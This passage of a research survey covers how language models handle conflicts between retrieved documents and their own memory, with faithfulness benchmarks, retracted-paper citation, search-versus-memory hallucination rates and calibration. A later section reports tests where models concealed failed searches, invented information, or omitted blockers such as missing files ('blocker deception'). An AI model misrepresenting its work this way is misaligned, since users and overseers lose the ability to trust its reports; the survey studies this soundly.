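GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted true corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones almost twice as often as Claude Opus. So a model can learn from its documents without accepting as many of their errors as GPT-4o did. If these rates applied to the examples above, GPT-4o would answer about 91% of the specialist questions and 89% of the textbook questions correctly, and Claude Opus about 93% of both. On the textbook questions, both would score below the 95% achieved from memory alone. These estimates are only a rough illustration, and Wu and colleagues caution that their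 documents contain far more errors than a normal search would return.

The models resisted large errors better than small ones. From memory, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 mg and 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Memory therefore helped the model reject absurd values, but published errors are more likely to be small ones, like the 45 mg dose it accepted.

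Adding four related documents reduced the share of false answers that GPT-4o adopted from 58.2% to 38.3%, though it also followed the correct document slightly less often (86.8% of the time, down from 90.3%). Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the answer from memory whenever the model's word probabilities suggested relatively more confidence in it. Among cases in which memory or the document was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. However, GPT-4o also wrongly kept its answer from memory more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

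In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tried to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Longpre and colleagues (2021) had found that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) had found that they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, using a single sentence with a wrong answer as the document. The five included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest models in any of these experiments.

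Jeripity Venkata explains this by distinguishing three situations, or regimes. If the model sees only a document and a question, the document's coherence matters most. Longpre's team had swapped names inside existing passages, which can leave clues that something is wrong, while Xie's team had used fluent passages written for the purpose. If the model has already given its own answer, how well it knows the fact matters most. If the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction outweighs everything else. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. The last two columns come from a subset of 100 questions.

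| Model | Document, then question (%) | Document after the model had answered (%) | Told to use only the document (%) | Told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

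For the first three models, deference looks like a default that an instruction can override. But in the last column, the prompt writer warned that the document might contain errors and told the model not to use it, whereas a research tool has to decide which documents to doubt without that help.

A better test of judgment is whether a model resists contradiction more when its own answer was right. In one version of the experiment, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the contradicting sentence. GPT-5.5 adopted the new answer 98.2% of the time when its earlier answer was right and 98.3% when it was wrong. Llama 4 was more selective, adopting the new answer 56.6% of the time when its earlier answer was right and 83.0% when it was wrong. It also rejected the claim that the father of the US senator Rand Paul was Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king who lived almost 4,000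 years ago.

GPT-5.5 did better when its earlier answer was part of an actual conversation. It then adopted the wrong answer for 94.6% of obscure subjects but 71.0% of famous ones. (The paper's discussion attributes the 94.6% to famous subjects, but its results table has them this way round.)

The figures in the table measure deference rather than accuracy, because the models could correctly answer only 40% to 62% of the questions from memory. The test is also artificial. When a user states something and then asks about it, accepting the statement can be a reasonable reading of the request. Jeripity Venkata did not vary how coherent the documents were, so that part of the explanation rests on the comparison of older studies.

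Documents can interfere with a model's memory even when they don't contradict it. Jeripity Venkata reports that Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that after seeing a passage, relevant or not, six models stopped giving an answer they knew in over 60% of cases.

### Faithfulness and gullibility

When a model adopts a false answer, all these experiments either simply record it or count it as a mistake, but many tests of context faithfulness count it as a success.

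*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on about 4,900 questions of three kinds. In 2,400, the passage is on the right topic but lacks the answer, and the model should reply "unknown". In 1,500, two documents disagree, and the model should reply "conflict". The other 1,000 are school science questions with a passage that supports a false answer. For the question of why a tree branch floats on water, the passage describes iron-like compounds in wood and shipbuilders who used magnetized timber, and the answer scored as correct is "Wood is magnetic".

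Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly. With the false passages it scored 47.5%, which Ming and colleagues describe as a significant gap in faithfulness. This second score is the share of questions on which GPT-4o gave the false answer, so it can't be compared directly with the first. A model with a perfect score on the second test would get every science question wrong.

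Other tests also favor answers that follow the passage, even when it is false. *Context-DPO* (2024) labels an answer taken from an altered passage "faithful" and one from memory "stubborn". *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval and rewards strict adherence to the false premise. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each passage with a version that lacks the answer, so that a model must also learn when not to reply, but it still treats a passage that contradicts real-world knowledge as enough to answer from. Training a model to do well on such tests may make it accept whatever passage it is given.

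*HalluLens* (2025) offers a good defense of this scoring based on following the user's instructions. When the user asks for an answer from a given text, the answer should match the text even if the text is wrong. FaithEval's prompt does include an instruction to use only the information in the context. A lawyer who asks about the color of a car in a witness statement wants the color given in the statement, and an editor checking a novel wants the facts of the novel. A model that silently corrects the text is useless for this kind of work, and the altered passages are a convenient way to test for this behavior.

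The defense covers questions about what a document says, but not questions about the world, for which the document is only evidence. A developer can't tell from the score whether a model distinguishes between the two. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model, uses only the "unknown" and "conflict" questions from FaithEval. It relates both types to legal practice, where case materials may be incomplete and searches may return contradictory documents. Those questions also seem the better measure for research, since a model can do well on them without endorsing anything false.

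These tests are hard for language models. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, answered 75.8% of questions correctly with the original passages, but replied "unknown" to only 7.4% of questions when the answer was removed. GPT-4 models spotted conflicts between documents 89% of the time on average, while Phi-3 models spotted them 6% of the time. Instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for conflicts lowered its accuracy on ordinary passages from 90% to 85%.

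*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) used 203 medical questions that compare treatments, together with reports of the clinical trials that answer them. The researchers replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unsuitable drug, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas or heroin. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or uncertain.

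Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments, but when given the reports, they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the real drug. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, the alterations increased the average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model. Following the trials is reasonable for a made-up word, because nothing in the model's training data contradicts them, but it is worrying that the models treated mustard gas in much the same way. Some of their written reasoning mentioned a problem and then explained it away. For example, one model wrote that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

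The questions ask what "these studies" show, so "higher" can be a correct reading of the evidence supplied. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually stick to their context, and they don't claim to know when models should depart from it. They object to the models giving these answers confidently and without a warning. A careful reader would report the trial's result and add that something must be wrong with the trial.

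Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that methods for improving factual accuracy can make models overconfident in what they know and less faithful to the context they are given.

### Attempts to improve the model's judgment

In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's errors change when it is pushed to rely on its documents. They gave small models passages with altered facts and separated errors where the model kept its own answer from errors where it took the wrong information from the passage. With ordinary retrieval on altered SQuAD passages, the rates were 16.4% and 7.1%, respectively. A method that adjusts the model's word probabilities in favor of the passage changed them to 9.0% and 16.4%, so the total rose slightly. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, a prompt designed for faithfulness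 reduced the total from 18.8% to 15.4%. Averaged over both methods and both sets of questions, the drop in one kind of error and the rise in the other almost canceled out.

Irrelevant passages also caused problems for some models. On RealtimeQA, where some passages are unrelated to the question, two methods of adjusting word probabilities lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 67.3% to about 62%, although they helped Mistral-7B on the same questions.

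Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to these methods suppressing all of the model's memory. In their alternative, the model first writes down what it believes about the question, then breaks this into separate facts. Software finds the parts of the document most similar to those facts, which is where any conflict should be. The model answers from these parts, considers whether the answer is reliable, and reads the rest of the document if necessary. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the score on altered SQuAD passages from 69.5% to 86.3%, and on unaltered ones from 95.2% to 96.6%.

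The procedure uses the model's memory to find conflicts, but the model still scores higher on the tests when it sides with the document. On the false science passages from FaithEval, the same model scored 7.6% without any passage, 63.3% with one, and 79.8% with the new procedure. When the researchers used ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead, the average score across their four tests was 17.1 points lower than with the full procedure, which they attribute to the model growing distrustful of the conflicting passages. Many of those passages were false, so some of the distrust was justified even though it lowered the score.

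*Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) trains models to ignore false passages. Each of its 1,653 examples contains a question, a true passage and a plausible invented one, on subjects such as law and science. The target answer uses only the true passage, whereas in fine-tuning on altered documents it comes from the false one. After training on 80% of the examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 98.2% of the test questions accurately, up from 77.0%, with GPT-4o as the grader. Its answers remained as helpful and detailed as before.

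That is a large gain from 20 training steps, but it's unclear what the model learned. The prompt forbade it to use its own knowledge, so in principle it had to recognize the invented passage from the text alone. If the invented passages share some quirk of style, the model could have learned to spot that. This would help it on the test questions, which came from the same set, but not with a real error in a real paper. The model also always had a true passage to choose, so these results don't show what it would do if a search returned only false ones.

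### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers whose findings turn out to be unreliable, for example because of fraud or an honest mistake, but usually leave them online with a notice attached. Retracted papers are difficult for a model that defers to its sources because the cited paper exists and says exactly what the model claims, so the citation would pass every check except whether the claim is true.

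A model's memory offers little protection against retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles, without web access, and asked whether the articles had been retracted. The models wrongly said no for 82% to 88% of them. They raised only 28 false alarms in a comparison set of 34,070 articles, so their usual answer was that a paper had not been retracted. Retractions break the independence assumption in the way described above, because the models learned from the same papers they can retrieve.

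In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote a question about the conclusion of each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. The questions asked which study had reached that conclusion, so naming the retracted paper was often correct, and the fault was in not mentioning the retraction. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned a retraction in 46. Grok 3 based 69 answers on them and mentioned a retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 based only one answer on a retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 answers, compared with five for ChatGPT-4o. A model that rarely invents references can therefore still cite retracted papers without a warning.

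Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested the free versions of nine AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper that linked a vaccine to autism. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 had the best result, handling all five requests correctly for eight of the 15 papers. Three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none.

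SciSpace included eight of the retracted papers in its topic overviews without a warning, and ChatGPT 5 included three. A low count can also mean that a tool failed to find the papers, and 15 papers are too few for a reliable ranking. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest the research tools may rely on databases that do not update often enough to catch retractions.

*MIT Technology Review* got similar results in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Consensus referred to 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to five, all without noting the retractions. Consensus admitted that its search engine had lacked good retraction data until recently, according to an excerpt on the site beSpacific.

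MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes how Elicit linked to a PDF with a retraction stamp across every page. The library warns that such tools often leave retractions out of the summary tables they generate, so a reader who doesn't open the paper may never learn that it was retracted. A tool that followed its documents closely enough would have reported the retraction.

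When a search finds only an older copy of a retracted paper, the retraction notice may be missing from both the document and the model's memory. Even a model that always chose correctly between the two would then miss the retraction, so it needs a third source. Asking a chatbot to check a list of references is not a reliable alternative. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that chatbots tested by Metze and colleagues gave hedged replies in a second round, such as that a paper was "worth double-checking". Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that software check each cited paper against Crossref or PubMed, which record retractions, after the model has written its answer. They also recommend that research tools omit retracted papers or flag them clearly, while general chatbots could still discuss them as history.

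## Comparisons of the same model with search and without it

The tests above give a model chosen documents. In ordinary use a model does its own searching, and the simplest way to measure how much this helps is to ask it the same questions with the search tool on and then off. The weights stay the same, so any difference comes from access to search. The comparison shows what search adds to a finished model and how that model behaves with only its parametric knowledge. It can't measure the effect of training a model to defer to retrieved documents, because the model has had the same training in both conditions.

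### GPT-5 with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, compares GPT-5 with and without web browsing. ChatGPT can browse the web by default, but many programs built on OpenAI's models don't let them browse. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 both to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when it relies on its own knowledge.

The prompts came from two public tests. LongFact has prompts for detailed answers about broad concepts or about specific objects, such as people and places. FActScore has prompts for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's earlier model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, and separate runs of o3 checked the claims on the web, ten at a time, and marked each one true, false or unsure. The table shows the percentage of claims with errors, first without search and then with it. The figures come from two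 of OpenAI's charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
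| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

Search helped most with biographies, where it removed between 73% and 86% of the errors. On broad concepts it removed at most slightly more than a third, and o4-mini made slightly more errors with search than without. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues about facts that follow no pattern. A biography is full of dates and places that can't be inferred if they are missing from the training data, while thousands of texts explain the same broad concept.

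The choice of model mattered more than search. On all three sets of prompts, GPT-5-thinking without search made fewer errors than o3 with it. A model can therefore learn to search and still become more accurate without it, at least when its developer works on both. However, o3 is a weak baseline. Without search, the older GPT-4o had error rates of 0.9%, 1.1% and 5.6%, so GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5-thinking on LongFact.

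The smallest differences in the table don't mean much, because the fact-checker was o3, which got about 5% of its own claims wrong with browsing on. Checking a claim is easier than writing one, but probably not so much easier that o3 could reliably tell an error rate of 0.7% from one of 1.1%.

Search makes a much bigger difference on short questions about obscure facts. Without the web, GPT-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions in SimpleQA correctly and 40% wrongly, while o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking can reach 95.1% with web search. That is close to a perfect score, since about 3% of the test's answers are thought to be faulty.

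The smaller models' results on SimpleQA also show that a developer can reduce offline errors without adding knowledge. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly, about the same as o4-mini's 24%, but it answered 26% incorrectly, compared with 75% for o4-mini. It made fewer errors because it declined about half the questions, while o4-mini declined almost none.

For prompts like those ChatGPT users send, OpenAI published results only with browsing on. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows errors in 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's, and at least one major error in 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's. The two models made about the same number of correct claims per response (7.2 and 7.7), so GPT-5-thinking's lower error rate did not come from saying much less. Its 4.5% error rate is still several times its rate on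 the public prompts with browsing, perhaps because users ask about things the web covers less well.

A different automatic grader produced these figures, and it agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the humans had missed. Even so, if the checked claims were typical, the 25% disagreement rate is higher than any of the models' error rates. The gap between GPT-5-thinking and o3 is more trustworthy than either model's figure, because the same grader scored both.

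OpenAI's newer reports test factuality on conversations in which users had flagged an error, which makes them harder than normal use. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the claims in GPT-5.5's answers were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but only 3% fewer of its responses contained an error, because it made more claims per response. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. Neither report specifies whether the models could search in these tests, so the results can't be attributed to either search or memory.

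The exact size of the improvement is also uncertain. OpenAI's launch announcement reported hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the company changed these to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then later changed them back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is large relative to a rate of about 4%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

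### Errors that remain with search on

LongFact and FActScore cover subjects that are well documented online, which is one reason the error rates are so low. For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues wrote 950 harder opening questions about research, medicine, law and coding. They based half of the research questions on papers with 5 to 30 citations and half on papers with more than 1,000. Another model then generated two follow-up questions in each conversation, and every question included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

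Outside coding, an automatic judge looked up the sources, including PDFs, and checked whether each one existed and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. The rates, which include true statements with the wrong source attached, are therefore much higher than OpenAI's. For coding, the judge counted responses that used invented software packages or functions. The table again shows the percentage without search first.

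| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 |
| Legal cases | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 |
| Coding | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

Search halved the average for Claude but cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. Search made no difference to GPT-5.2's legal answers or Claude's code.

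For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted the two kinds of failure separately. With search, wrong or nonexistent references fell from 28.1% of claims to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude, a drop of about four fifths for each model.

Subtracting these figures from the totals in the table leaves the share of claims that cited a real source which did not support them. For Claude, this share fell from about 45% without search to 23% with it. For GPT-5.2, it was 47% without search and 46% with it. GPT-5.2 cited more real references with search, so the share of those references that failed to support their claims fell from about two thirds to a half. Counting only fake references would have shown a large improvement in GPT-5.2 but missed nearly all of its remaining errors.

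These errors are hard to notice without opening the cited paper. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

Fan and colleagues think the problem arises partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. A model that can't open a paper has only the title and perhaps an abstract, and may guess the rest. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedia-type pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Claude's score may therefore be better partly because it chose sources that are easier to read, and a researcher might still prefer the papers.

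The judge is less reliable on content than on whether a reference exists. In a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of judgments about content. The annotators agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. The judge's errors could shift the figures by several points, but they can't account for a rate near 50%.

Search also doesn't stop a model from building on its own mistakes. Depending on the model and subject, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates tended to rise from one turn to the next.

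### Guessing when search is off

A model that can usually search might have less need to learn to recognize when its memory is unreliable, so training it to search could make it careless when search is off. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, looks at first like an example.

The evidence comes from a test by the company Artificial Analysis, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, ranging from law to software engineering. The models get no documents or tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect. The hallucination rate is

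i / (p + i + a)

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of questions that the model declined. Correct answers don't appear in the formula, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model Artificial Analysis had tested at the time. karozieminski's *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* calls it the worst flagship model for citation work because its hallucination rate was 86%. That rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions the model didn't get fully right. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and it declined the other six or got them partly right, so the rate is 37 out of 43. With the same formula, GPT-5-thinking's 40% hallucination rate on SimpleQA would become 89%.

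The table shows how much a comparison of models can depend on the measure. The percentages of wrong answers follow from the published accuracy and either the hallucination rate or the net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong).

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39 | 49 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 86 |
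| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79 | 12 | 57 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, wrong answers fell by about 12 percentage points, but the hallucination rate rose. This rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Because GPT-5.5 knew more, those were the questions it found hardest, and it guessed on nearly all of them. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower rate because it usually declined to answer, but when it did answer, it was wrong more often than right.

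GPT-5.5's rate is still a fault. It was told not to guess, and a reader can't tell which 37 answers are wrong. But the conclusion about citation work doesn't follow, because AA-Omniscience involves neither search nor citations. A test like HalluHard would be much better evidence.

The rate also doesn't show that search training made GPT-5.5 careless. Testing this would require comparing two copies of the same model, one trained to search and one not, with search turned off for both. AA-Omniscience compares finished products that differ in size, training data and many other respects.

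Another explanation is unrelated to search. Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual tests and rewards encourage models to guess. Partial knowledge seems to make them guess more. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure item leaves a faint trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess.

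Search training could still add to the problem if it rewarded only correct answers, as Jin and colleagues' training did. The reward would then be the cause, and a developer could change it without giving up search.

Later models suggest that search doesn't have to lead to heavy guessing. On the same test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. OpenAI tests both models on tasks that need search. The drop doesn't prove that search training is harmless, since OpenAI may have offset any damage with other training, as it tried to do with GPT-5.

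As of late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model. This version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, at 8%. In September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported on the original test was 1%, for another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. Such models know very little, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

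### When the search tool fails

In these tests, the model has no search tool and nobody expects it to look anything up. A search failure during a task that needs search is more dangerous, because the user may believe the answer comes from sources the model has just read.

OpenAI gave models tasks that required browsing, then disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes. It counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. o3 responded deceptively in 61% of cases and GPT-5-thinking in 11%. Earlier models would make up information when the tool was unreliable.

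OpenAI had trained GPT-5-thinking on this kind of task and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. The drop from 61% to 11% is therefore good evidence that a developer can train a model to report a broken tool, but weaker evidence that the model is generally honest about missing information. GPT-5-thinking improved much less on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary details. It recognized 53% of the cases where it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3.

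In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simpler version of the test. The model gets a task that would normally require search, but it has no search tool, and it fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that it couldn't search. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran this test without the instructions its products use to discourage such deception, so failures in ChatGPT are probably rarer.

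In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessors to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". An unreported missing file affects the reader much as an unreported failed search does, because the answer appears to rest on material that the model never saw. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. Because the fix is in the prompt rather than the weights, other software that uses the models may need similar instructions.

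## Measurements of confidence and of willingness to say "I don't know"

A wrong answer does less damage when it comes with a warning that it might be wrong. Several teams have therefore prompted models to give a confidence level with each answer, usually as a percentage, and compared it with how often the answers were right. Others have counted how often models decline questions they can't answer. Both kinds of test can show whether a model becomes less confident or declines more often when the retrieved documents are unhelpful.

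### Two measures of calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, and *acc_b* and *conf_b* are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts, does without bins:

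Brier = (1/N) · Σ (q_i − y_i)²

In this formula, *q_i* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y_i* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It states 90% confidence in five, of which four are right, and 60% in the other five, of which two are right. The 90% bin is off by 10 percentage points and the 60% bin by 20, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer adds 0.01 at 90% confidence and 0.16 at 60%, while each wrong answer adds 0.81 at 90% and 0.36 at 60%. The total is 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.225.

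Another model also gets six of the ten right, but gives 60% confidence every time. Its ECE is a perfect 0, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's 0.225. For this reason, some researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for this model and 0.71 for the first model, which uses two confidence levels.

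### Confidence after training to search

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of what training does to confidence. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion weights. One answered from memory, one had a prompt that let it search, and one was trained by reinforcement learning with search. The training followed the *Search-R1* recipe, which rewards correct answers regardless of the model's confidence.

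The researchers measured average confidence only on questions that all three versions got wrong, so that differences in difficulty would not distort the comparison. They used Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two articles. They also ran a similar experiment on mathematics problems, replacing the search engine with a tool that runs Python code. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, followed by the average confidence on the questions all three versions got wrong.

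| Test | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

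With search, the model became more accurate but also more confident in its wrong answers. On Natural Questions, its confidence in wrong answers rose by about 2 percentage points with prompted search and by another 5 with training. On HotpotQA, it rose by more than 5 points at each step. With the code tool, confidence in wrong answers fell at each step.

So reinforcement learning for correct answers doesn't always inflate confidence. But the experiment changed both the tool and the subject, so the difference could come from mathematics rather than search. A better control would train the same model on the same factual questions without search, as Jin and colleagues did when they measured accuracy.

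The model was also badly overconfident before it searched for anything, with 88% confidence in its wrong answers from memory. Search training increased its confidence in mistakes, which clearly made them harder to spot, but the effect on overall calibration is less certain. If the model was about as confident in all its answers from memory as in the wrong ones, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by roughly 72 points on Natural Questions before training. After training, its ECE on the same test was 0.528, a gap of about 53 points, because accuracy had risen more than confidence. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives a gap of 67 points before training and 70 after.

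### Commercial models with web search

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested commercial models on 783 questions about facts that predate the models' training cutoffs. In a revised version, with experiments from August 2026, each model answered once from memory and once with up to two web searches, and stated its confidence each time. The table gives the figures without search, then with search.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score |
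|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 → 84.6 | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 → 74.7 | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 → 90.7 | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 → 86.8 | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.41 |

Kale concludes that search makes the models more accurate but systematically overconfident. The reported numbers don't support the claim of overconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence alone can't push a model's ECE above its error rate. GPT-5 got 9.3% of the questions wrong with search, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.093, but its ECE in the table is 0.17. The other three models also exceed their limits, though Claude Haiku 4.5 does so only slightly.

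The Brier scores are further off. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had claimed 100% confidence in every answer, its score with search would have been about 0.13 instead of 0.41. A score that high requires low confidence in many correct answers, which is the opposite of overconfidence. Kale's counts of answers that search corrected or made wrong are also incompatible with the accuracy figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the study is weak evidence about calibration in commercial models.

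Kale's results suggest that repeated searching is a warning sign that an answer may be wrong. GPT-5-mini was right 94% of the time when it chose not to search, 86% after one search and 65% after two. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 89%, 84% and 52%. The extra searches probably didn't cause the errors, since models tend to search again when a question is hard. But a well-calibrated model would be less confident after needing a second search.

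### Why unhelpful passages can raise confidence

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference between search and code comes from the feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message, while a web search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The model may then treat finding pages as evidence that its answer is right, especially if the pages share words with the question.

One of Kale's examples fits this explanation. When asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016, the model searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and answered Renata Avila, a later chief executive, instead of Pavel Richter. It had found a genuine page about the right organization, and nothing on the page suggested a mistake.

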